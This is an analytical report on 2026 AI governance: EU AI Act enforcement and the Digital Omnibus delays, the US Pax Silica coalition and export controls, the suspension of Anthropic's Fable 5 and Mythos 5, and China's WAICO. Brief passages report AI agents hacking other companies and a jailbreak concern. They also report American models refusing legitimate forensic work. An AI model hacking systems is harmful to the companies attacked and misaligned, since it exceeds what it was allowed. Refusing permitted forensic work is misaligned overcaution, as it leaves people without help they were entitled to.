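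*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and several of the summer's incidents happened during tests. If the exclusion applies to those tests, the AI Office may have little authority over models before release, when their developers understand them least.

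These cases could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a total of ten years. This would keep slow investigations from running out of time, but AI models may go through several generations before a company pays.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

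Regnier's "fully enforced" was an exaggeration, because the EU had postponed the high-risk rules less than seven weeks earlier through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
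| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking artificial content, for generators on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus also added prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these together as the ninth prohibited practice. A provider whose system was not built for this purpose still breaks the law if the system could foreseeably produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards.

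The AI Office is now also the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect premises in the EU, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until a company cooperates. A company such as Google therefore deals with one supervisor for most of its AI, rather than possibly many national ones.

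Other changes loosened the Act. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Machinery moves to its own safety law, to which equivalent AI requirements must be added by August 2028. The eight older bans, the duties on general-purpose models and the 10²⁵ presumption did not change. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

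For high-risk systems, though, the effect is larger than the 16 months suggest. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside most of the rules for years. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

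### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argued that a jurisdiction's rules spread through companies when five conditions are all met: a large market, the ability to enforce the rules, strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products that companies cannot sensibly vary by market. She had ordinary goods and data in mind, and a frontier model meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

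The EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich by world standards. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell in China, so they could not easily replace European customers. Losing access to the EU market would matter less to a developer that gives its model away. A Chinese company that publishes open weights earns nothing directly from European downloads, and ordering it to leave the market would not remove the copies Europeans already have.

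Enforcement capacity is weaker. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget. Since developers must do most of the testing themselves, a small team can still do a lot by asking the right questions, but it would struggle to check the answers of a dozen companies that each release several models a year.

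Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Their sample excludes the United States, where California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When a company does something that both EU and California law require, it is hard to know which law caused it.

Relocating does little to free a developer from the AI Act's duties, because they depend on where it offers the model. A company that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still have to give the AI Office the same documents. Keeping a model in-house may help a developer avoid these duties. If it uses its best model only for its own research, it has no European customers to lose, and it is unclear how far the Act applies.

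The most disputed condition is whether a company can handle a model differently in each market, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems and saw no reason to keep a weaker version for everyone else, whereas an AI company can keep the same model everywhere and cheaply vary only the paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customising it for each market would cost more than applying the Code worldwide.

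How far a European rule reaches depends on the duty it imposes. A company can prepare a summary of training data only for the EU, but training a model to refuse questions about pathogens changes the model for everybody, unless the developer maintains two versions. Filters that run outside the model fall in between, since a company can switch them on by country. Companies can also delay a product in the EU or withhold it. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, mainly over privacy law. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora there more than two months after the tool's initial release.

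### A developer's choice

In this invented example, a developer expects a new model to earn $500 million a month for a year, with $100 million of that from Europe. The tests and documents that the EU requires cost $50 million. The extra safeguards also turn away some legitimate customers, which reduces sales by 1 percent wherever the safeguards apply. A separate European version costs another $60 million.

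| Choice | Tests and documents | Separate version | Lost sales | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply EU duties worldwide | $50m | none | $60m | $110m |
| Apply them only in Europe | $50m | $60m | $12m | $122m |
| Release in Europe three months late, with its own version | $50m | $60m | $309m | $419m |

Here the developer does best by applying the EU's duties worldwide, which gives people in Brazil or Kenya the same safeguards as Europeans. But this saves little compared with making a separate European version, which becomes cheaper if the safeguards cost more than 1.25 percent of sales. At 2 percent, applying the duties worldwide costs $170 million, compared with $134 million for the separate version.

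Time matters even more. If the European tests add three months to the developer's schedule, delaying the release everywhere costs about $1.6 billion, while delaying it only in Europe costs $419 million. The developer therefore delays only the European release, and customers elsewhere get the less tested model first.

The developer could also ignore the law. If this model is its whole business, the largest fine is 3 percent of $6 billion, or $180 million. That is more than the $110 million cost of complying, but the fine alone would justify complying only if the developer saw at least a 61 percent chance of having to pay it in full. Losing access to the market is a stronger threat, since two months without European customers would cost $200 million.

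The Brussels effect is therefore most likely for safeguards that are cheap, fast and built into the model. Companies have the most reason to limit slow or expensive safeguards to Europe, though these may matter most for dangerous capabilities.

### What other countries have copied

Rules also spread when legislatures copy them. Schwab and colleagues provide the best count so far. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They read the original texts, recorded a provision as absent only after completing a search, and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction.

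A survey of twenty jurisdictions found 101 relevant instruments. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of the four matters, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Forty-two of the instruments define general-purpose AI or something close to it, including only five of the twenty binding ones. South Africa had withdrawn its draft policy in April and had no qualifying instruments.

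The sample includes 17 jurisdictions besides the EU, France and Germany, which the AI Act already covers. Of these 17, only South Korea has adopted the EU's technique of bringing general-purpose models into scope by a capability threshold or official designation. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place mandatory duties on providers, but none had passed when the study closed.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their study is tilted towards Europe, because they took their categories partly from the AI Act, which made the EU certain to look thorough. They also chose the jurisdictions instead of sampling them at random, and they read what the rules require without observing whether anyone obeys. Similar rules aren't proof of copying, since several governments draw on the same OECD and G7 texts. Even so, they found very little binding law like Europe's, and the low count is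 more convincing because their method favours Europe.

South Korea and Japan are useful comparisons because both have passed national AI laws. South Korea's Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, places duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that deploy other people's models. Japan's law of May 2025 mainly promotes research and adoption. It calls for companies to cooperate with the government, and guidelines supply most of the detail. Schwab and colleagues found Japanese provisions on all four matters, but none in binding law.

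| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a model comes under the rules | Description, presumption above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Description, threshold of 10²⁶ operations, designation, or context of use | Description |
| Assessing risks | Binding on providers of models with systemic risk | Binding on AI business operators | Voluntary |
| Evaluating the model | Binding on the same providers | No binding duty on developers | Voluntary |
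| Largest fine | For model providers, 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 30 million won, about $20,000 | None |

South Korea's law follows the structure of the European law but uses the American threshold. Its penalties are much smaller than Europe's, and a $20,000 fine would not change any frontier developer's decisions. The law may still help Korean officials, who now have a legal basis for asking foreign companies for risk assessments.

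### The Council of Europe convention

European rules can also reach other countries by treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. It obliges governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to provide legal remedies and to manage risks.

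The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026: the EU and 20 states, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a Council of Europe meeting in Chișinău. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from the organisation's member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three member states. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and the present administration is very unlikely to ratify.

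Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their count because it addresses AI in general and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models. Each party can also choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to them through the AI Act, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A country can therefore join without adopting anything like the Act. No African state took part in the negotiations, and the only Asian participants were Israel and Japan.

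### Why Brussels postponed its own law

The official reason for the Omnibus, given in its preamble, is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as was the work of setting up national authorities. The European Parliament gave the same reason when it backed a delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The delays were real, and they explain the new dates, since it would have been unreasonable to make companies comply before anyone had told them how. They do not explain why the EU also relaxed the duty on staff training and moved machinery to a separate law.

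Concerns about competitiveness explain those changes better. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission publicly refused that month, then proposed the Omnibus in November. The final text gives competitiveness as a reason for simplifying the rules on regulated products, and it extends concessions for small companies to some medium-sized ones.

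American pressure is the hardest cause to assess. In February 2025 and again in August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules target American companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules. He spoke five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so his demand cannot have caused the proposal, though the earlier threats might have. Most American complaints concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets rather than the AI Act.

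The content of the Omnibus suggests that Washington was not its main cause. The obvious way for the EU to please American frontier developers was to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on them. The EU left those duties alone and gave the AI Office more power over the same companies' products. The delay it did grant helps sellers of recruitment software and makers of medical devices, many of which are European.

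Pressure could still affect enforcement, where concessions are much harder to see because the Commission can ask another question instead of imposing a fine, and need not say why. The EU has also joined the American-led Pax Silica, so it has another relationship to protect. Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues set out to test, calls enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The first decision against an American company will be better evidence of whether pressure affects enforcement than anything in the Omnibus.

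### Whether Europe has given up leadership

AI Central called the revision of the AI Act a retreat, and Leicht argues that the Act has faltered. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels gained time without fixing the rules. The Commission responds to charges of retreat by saying that it is simplifying the law, and the text of the Omnibus refers to easing compliance without lowering the level of protection.

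The Commission's reply is not convincing for high-risk systems. People who apply for jobs or loans in 2027 will have less protection than the original Act promised, and the exemption for systems already on sale will prolong the gap. The delay also makes Europe a weaker model for other countries, because legislators in Brazil or Kenya who want to know whether the high-risk rules work, and what they cost, will have no European experience to study before 2028.

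For frontier models, the critics are wrong so far. Europe had no power to fine or restrict a general-purpose model in 2024, and now it can do both. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator on the day the powers took effect. That fairly describes its legal authority, but a unit of 36 people has yet to show what it can do with those powers.

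The Commission also seems to want more than the Brussels effect can deliver. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that Brussels was looking towards a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections. On 19 November, after the elections, Trump had told the leaders in Shenzhen that he still opposed global regulation.

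## Access to American chips and models as a basis for alliance

The United States has leverage over foreign governments because they want its products, above all the chips that train and run AI models, whereas the EU has leverage over foreign companies because they want its customers. The Trump administration has dropped the Biden-era tiers for chip buyers and is building a coalition around access to American technology, but it has kept the power to refuse that access.

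### Who holds which part of the chain

No country makes advanced AI entirely on its own.

| Part of the supply chain | Main holders |
|---|---|
| Critical minerals, especially refining | China |
| Machines and materials for making chips | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | South Korea |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | Taiwan |
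| Design of AI processors | The United States |
| Cloud services and frontier models | The United States, then China |

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) stresses that American companies need European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers just as those countries need American processors. But the United States has far more computing power and can restrict some foreign companies' exports. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel, which found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 percent, and all other countries together about 10 percent. Under the American "foreign direct product" rules, companies that use American technology to build some chipmaking equipment in other countries need Washington's permission to export it.

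An export control is a national rule that requires permission to send a technology to foreigners or share it with them. Permission usually comes as a licence from the US Commerce Department. Officials can attach conditions that specify the buyer, the building and the use, forbid resale, limit who may use the chips remotely, and require records and inspections. Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer started late because the government was waiting for an American licence, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October 2026 by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

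The United Arab Emirates shows how a licence can change a partner's behaviour. In 2023 G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, began replacing its Chinese hardware. No law in Abu Dhabi banned that hardware, but G42 could not expect to keep buying American chips if it kept using it. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following year. In February 2026, G42 announced an assurance framework designed to meet the compliance demands of the Pax Silica coalition (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026).

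A hypothetical example shows the limits of this influence. Suppose American chips and models are worth 100 a year to a country, and the best alternative is worth 70. The country will accept American conditions that reduce the value of the American products by up to 30. Once it has built its data centres and trained its staff around those products, switching would cost it 40. The alternative is then worth only 30, so the country will accept conditions that reduce the value by up to 70. A careful government will foresee this and want guarantees before it commits.

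### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, the day the White House published its AI action plan. Consortia of companies propose "full-stack" packages to the Commerce Department. Each package must include chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The consortium also names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it wants. If the department selects the package, the companies can get priority for government loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk. They must still comply with export controls and obtain any required export licences.

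The programme is mainly a way of selling, and it suits a ministry that wants a working system but has few engineers to assemble one. It also makes the ministry less likely to combine American chips with Chinese models, which a country buying each part separately could easily do.

American officials describe buying American chips and models as a form of independence. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts global governance with "real AI sovereignty". Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, prefers the term "innovation sovereignty". Decode39 explains this as a country becoming sovereign by contributing something the others need, without rebuilding the whole supply chain at home. This advice suits the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines have no substitute, but it is less useful to a country with nothing scarce to contribute.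 Such a country can keep its data at home and choose its own applications, but it will depend on a foreign licence for the next generation of chips.

### What the Pax Silica Declaration commits its signatories to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long and sets out what its signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". They intend to cooperate on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to frontier models. They want to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity. These are standard Western complaints about China, which the text does not name. The closest it comes to joint export controls is a statement that the signatories "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce each other's policies protecting sensitive technology.

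The most important promise for smaller members is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or entitle one to anything. It creates no secretariat, budget, voting rule or procedure for expelling a member, and it does not cover testing models or reporting accidents.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as the front end of the American effort to promote its technology abroad. On that view, the lack of obligations is acceptable because the agreements that matter are those between Washington and each partner. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* makes a similar point about the "hub-and-spoke model", which lets the United States draw on each partner's strengths. The arrangement also lets Washington bargain with partners one at a time.

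### How the membership grew

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026)). Another seven had joined by the following June, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Ten more joined at the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, which brought the total to 24. Tanner and colleagues list these ten as Kazakhstan, four European signatories (Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU) and five Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Italy became the 25th signatory at the end of July, and the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026) presents the decision as proof of the importance of the transatlantic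 partnership. Canada and Mexico had still not joined in August.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration after France had opposed joining, according to Brookings, which takes the disagreement as a sign of Europe's fragmentation. France's reluctance is unsurprising, since it has long argued for European alternatives to American technology. The European Commission tries to satisfy both supporters and opponents of joining. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and mentions a new European law on chips in the same paragraph. The EU appears to want American supply now while reducing its need for it over time, which the declaration does not forbid.

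A larger group signed a second text at the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, also called the AI Opportunity Statement. Its 35 signatories, including the United States, support "a pro-growth regulatory environment", plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting AI technology together. The statement covers both open and closed models, which suits countries that build on freely available models. It also comes closer than the declaration to asking for a change in domestic law, since critics will quote it to any signatory government that proposes strict rules. But the wording is loose enough that almost any AI law could pass as "pro-growth".

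### Money and pilot projects

In March 2026, the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Helberg told the Council on Foreign Relations that the fund was a way to "leverage public dollars", and the hoped-for partners include Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the money Congress had provided or the department had spent.

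The first project to use the fund is in Panama. Sensitive cargo such as AI chips would carry a cryptographic record of its origin, software would estimate the risk of each shipment, and customs officers would clear qualifying cargo faster. If the pilot works, the State Department wants to extend the "Silicon Highway" to other members. Bean notes that the tracking data could also help enforce export controls. That may matter more to Washington than faster clearance, because smugglers move restricted chips through third countries. The department offered up to three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, and applications closed on 20 August. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no sign of a winner.

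The largest proposal is an industrial hub on the Philippine island of Luzon for processing minerals, packaging chips and manufacturing. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) compares its area to 3,000 football fields and reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against it in November. There is also the Foundry School, a training scheme with Stanford University. Bean, who supports the coalition, found "few tangible outcomes" by August and urged Washington to announce real investments before its first anniversary in December.

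### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, three weeks after signing the Pax Silica Declaration. No other country is known to have joined both.

A month later, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. American officials wrote in the draft, which The Jerusalem Post (2026) quotes at length, that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They said signing the Statement was a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Countries that joined the Chinese framework would lose their place in the American one. An unnamed US official said a country can hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative China designed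 to advance another. The Chinese embassy replied that politicising technology would only stifle progress in AI.

The official has a reasonable point about secrets, since members who share information about smuggling routes or supply-chain weaknesses need to know who else will see it. But the declaration sets up no such exchange, and the draft goes well beyond what one would require. Brookings points out that "duplicative" could also describe a joint project among Japan, South Korea and Europe that has nothing to do with China. The analyst Rui Ma, quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, warned that the world is watching one side use supply chains as a weapon while the other promotes open technology.

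It is not clear that Washington ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not learn whether or when it would be sent, and the State Department would not discuss it. No later report appears to confirm that any government received it.

Kazakhstan did not choose between the American and Chinese camps. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) described growing pressure on the country in August, but RUSI still counted it in both camps on 22 October. Kazakhstan has practical reasons for working with both. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published, and Google has agreed to run a cloud node in the capital. China also supplies parts of several layers of the country's AI stack. Kazakhstan has minerals that both sides want, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told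 the Shanghai conference that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

Washington does not seem to have punished Kazakhstan. In September, the US consul general said relations had "never been stronger" (Kemelova (2026), in *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says*). The business deals are better evidence, since diplomats often say such things. On 2 October, Kazakhstan's telecoms company signed an initial agreement on a new data centre with the local arm of Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The centre is part of a planned $10 billion site with 100,000 processors. The US could still stop the plan by withholding licences, and that threat would worry Kazakhstan far more than expulsion from a coalition that guarantees its members no benefits.

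On 15 November, a smaller group of ten countries signed the coalition's next text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), they agreed on shared definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and planned five working groups, again without treaty obligations. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did the EU, Germany or Italy, so its absence is weak evidence of exclusion. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the ten "an exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). An inner group may allow Washington to get closer cooperation without forcing the others to choose.

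### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration tested its partners' trust more severely with an order to an American company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. Fable was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model that the company had offered to only a few customers because of its hacking ability (Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026)).

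On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order could include Anthropic's foreign employees, and did, because American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

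Anthropic could not comply with the order as written because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since many foreigners live in the United States. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to the models, revoked it for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

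The department never published the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company called the weaknesses minor and common to other models, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the most likely legal basis was the export control act of 2018. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials often send such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but this order covered every foreigner.

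Access to Anthropic's models returned in stages. A defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and access resumed on 1 July.

Both models were still offline when the second Pax Silica summit opened on 25 June. American officials were therefore asking other governments to build on American AI while the Commerce Department was preventing those governments from using two of the best American models.

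The most detailed public criticism came from five Democratic senators in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the security concern might have been real, but objected that nobody could predict when the government would act again, so allies and companies would "plan around that uncertainty", perhaps by adopting Chinese models. They asked the administration nine questions, including which laws it would rely on, how a company could appeal, and how it would avoid cutting off allied users. They also asked for a public framework set by law.

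Some of the senators' evidence is thin. They noted that a blacklisted Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but share prices move for many reasons. They also mentioned a company that had to rely on a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models refused to help with the forensic work. Cautious safeguards caused that refusal, not export controls, but the case does show that a Chinese model was good enough to be useful when an American one was not available.

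### Whether the withdrawal helped or hurt the American offer

The withdrawal arguably strengthened access as a basis for alliance. A model with serious hacking skills and weak safeguards also endangers America's partners, and the US government showed that it could take one off the market in an evening. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a transparent process set by law. The staged return also gave trusted partners access that others did not have, so governments now have a reason to want to be on that list next time.

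Allied governments did not withdraw their support either. Thirty-four countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement while the models were still offline, and Italy joined Pax Silica a month after the models returned. But signing a non-binding text commits a government to almost nothing. It is too early to know whether hospitals, banks and ministries outside the United States will put American models into systems they cannot easily change, which would be better evidence of support.

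The argument that the order hurt is that it applied to foreign nationals whether they were British nurses or Chinese intelligence officers, even though Britain was a founding member of Pax Silica. If membership does not help an ally in the first real emergency, it is hard to see what being a "trusted partner" is worth. In the invented example above, suppose the government now sees a one in ten chance each year that supply stops, which would leave it with a loss of 50 instead of a gain of 100. The American offer is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. The alternative is still worth 70, so Washington can ask the government to give up 15 in concessions, down from 30.

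The withdrawal probably did more harm than good to the American offer, though the harm is mainly to models. Installed chips keep working when Washington stops the next shipment, and nobody else sells enough comparable chips. Customers can lose access within an hour to a model that runs on an American company's servers, and Chinese open-weight models offer a substitute that no government can recall once downloaded. According to The Next Web, the head of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, put the Chinese share of downloads at 41 percent. Chinese supply also carries risks because Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to its leading models, though these would affect only future releases.

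### Where the mechanism breaks

Washington wants more loyalty from its partners than the Pax Silica Declaration requires. Joining WAICO does not breach the declaration, and the draft letter contained an exclusivity rule that the signatories had never agreed to. The United States has not been strict about its own ties with China. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* pointed out that in the week of the coalition's launch, Washington announced that it would let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China. Partners may reasonably wonder why they should give up Chinese ties that American companies are allowed to keep.

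Neither the $250 million fund nor private investment will hold the coalition together. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. At that rate, they spend as much as the fund holds in about three hours. Kazakhstan's planned data centre would cost forty times as much as the fund. Private investors can supply such sums, but they will invest where they expect a return, whether or not the country has signed an agreement.

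Washington's threat to refuse a licence remains powerful and can change what a company like G42 buys. Washington could use the same power for safety, for example by making a licence conditional on guarding models against theft or reporting serious accidents. But the threat works best on countries that already depend on American supply, and each use gives other countries a reason to avoid that dependence. American officials could weaken that incentive by promising allies notice, an explanation and a quick way to regain access whenever they restrict a model. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the AI Opportunity Statement contains such a promise.

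## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is courting many of the governments that hesitate to depend on American technology. It has offered them membership in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty organisation with no political test for entry. Separately, Chinese companies publish open-weight models that anyone can download, whether or not their government has signed any agreement.

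### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai agreement

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It set out principles but created no institution. China (2025) later resubmitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology. Under the initiative, states should give development and security equal weight and govern AI through dialogue. The text also stresses national sovereignty and describes AI as a global public good.

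Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its AI action plan. He also presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to Guey and colleagues, the Chinese plan's principles are benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation; human rights are not listed.

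Xi took the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 Chinese officials were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The next day Xi called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presented WAICO as the first of its kind. Whether it is the first depends on the definition, because the Global Partnership on AI was also a body of governments and is six years older, but never had a treaty of its own.

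China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that work to get the organisation running was continuing (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement is probably not in force yet, since treaties of this kind normally need several ratifications. Chinese officials call every signatory a "founding member", but most have not yet ratified the agreement.

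### What the agreement sets up

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is not part of the UN. The fullest account of its structure is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for Europe's standards bodies. It describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state can become a member, and the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups.

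The organisation has three work priorities:

1. Capacity-building, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges between policymakers, so that developing countries get access to AI technology and services.
2. Matching supply with demand. A government that wants AI for its farms or hospitals would find a supplier through WAICO, which would also encourage members to build open-source software together.
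3. Supporting the UN, by helping to carry out its Global Digital Compact (a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation) and its development goals.

None of the three covers testing frontier models or reporting accidents. The agreement does mention reducing risks and promoting safe and trustworthy AI, so the Council could set up a working group on testing or accident reporting, but it would have no existing work to build on.

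After the signing, WAICO was still settling its leadership and internal governance. Neither SESEC nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives a voting rule, a budget or the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force. These gaps matter more than they might in a larger body because China is so much richer than the other members. If members paid in proportion to their UN dues, China would supply roughly three-quarters of the money. The other members could still outvote it under majority voting, while a consensus rule would let any member, from China to Lesotho, block a decision. Staffing matters as well, because the Secretariat in Shanghai would prepare most of what the Council sees and might rely on officials lent by China.

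### Who joined and who stayed away

| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Joined on 30 and 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Togo, Sudan |
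| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
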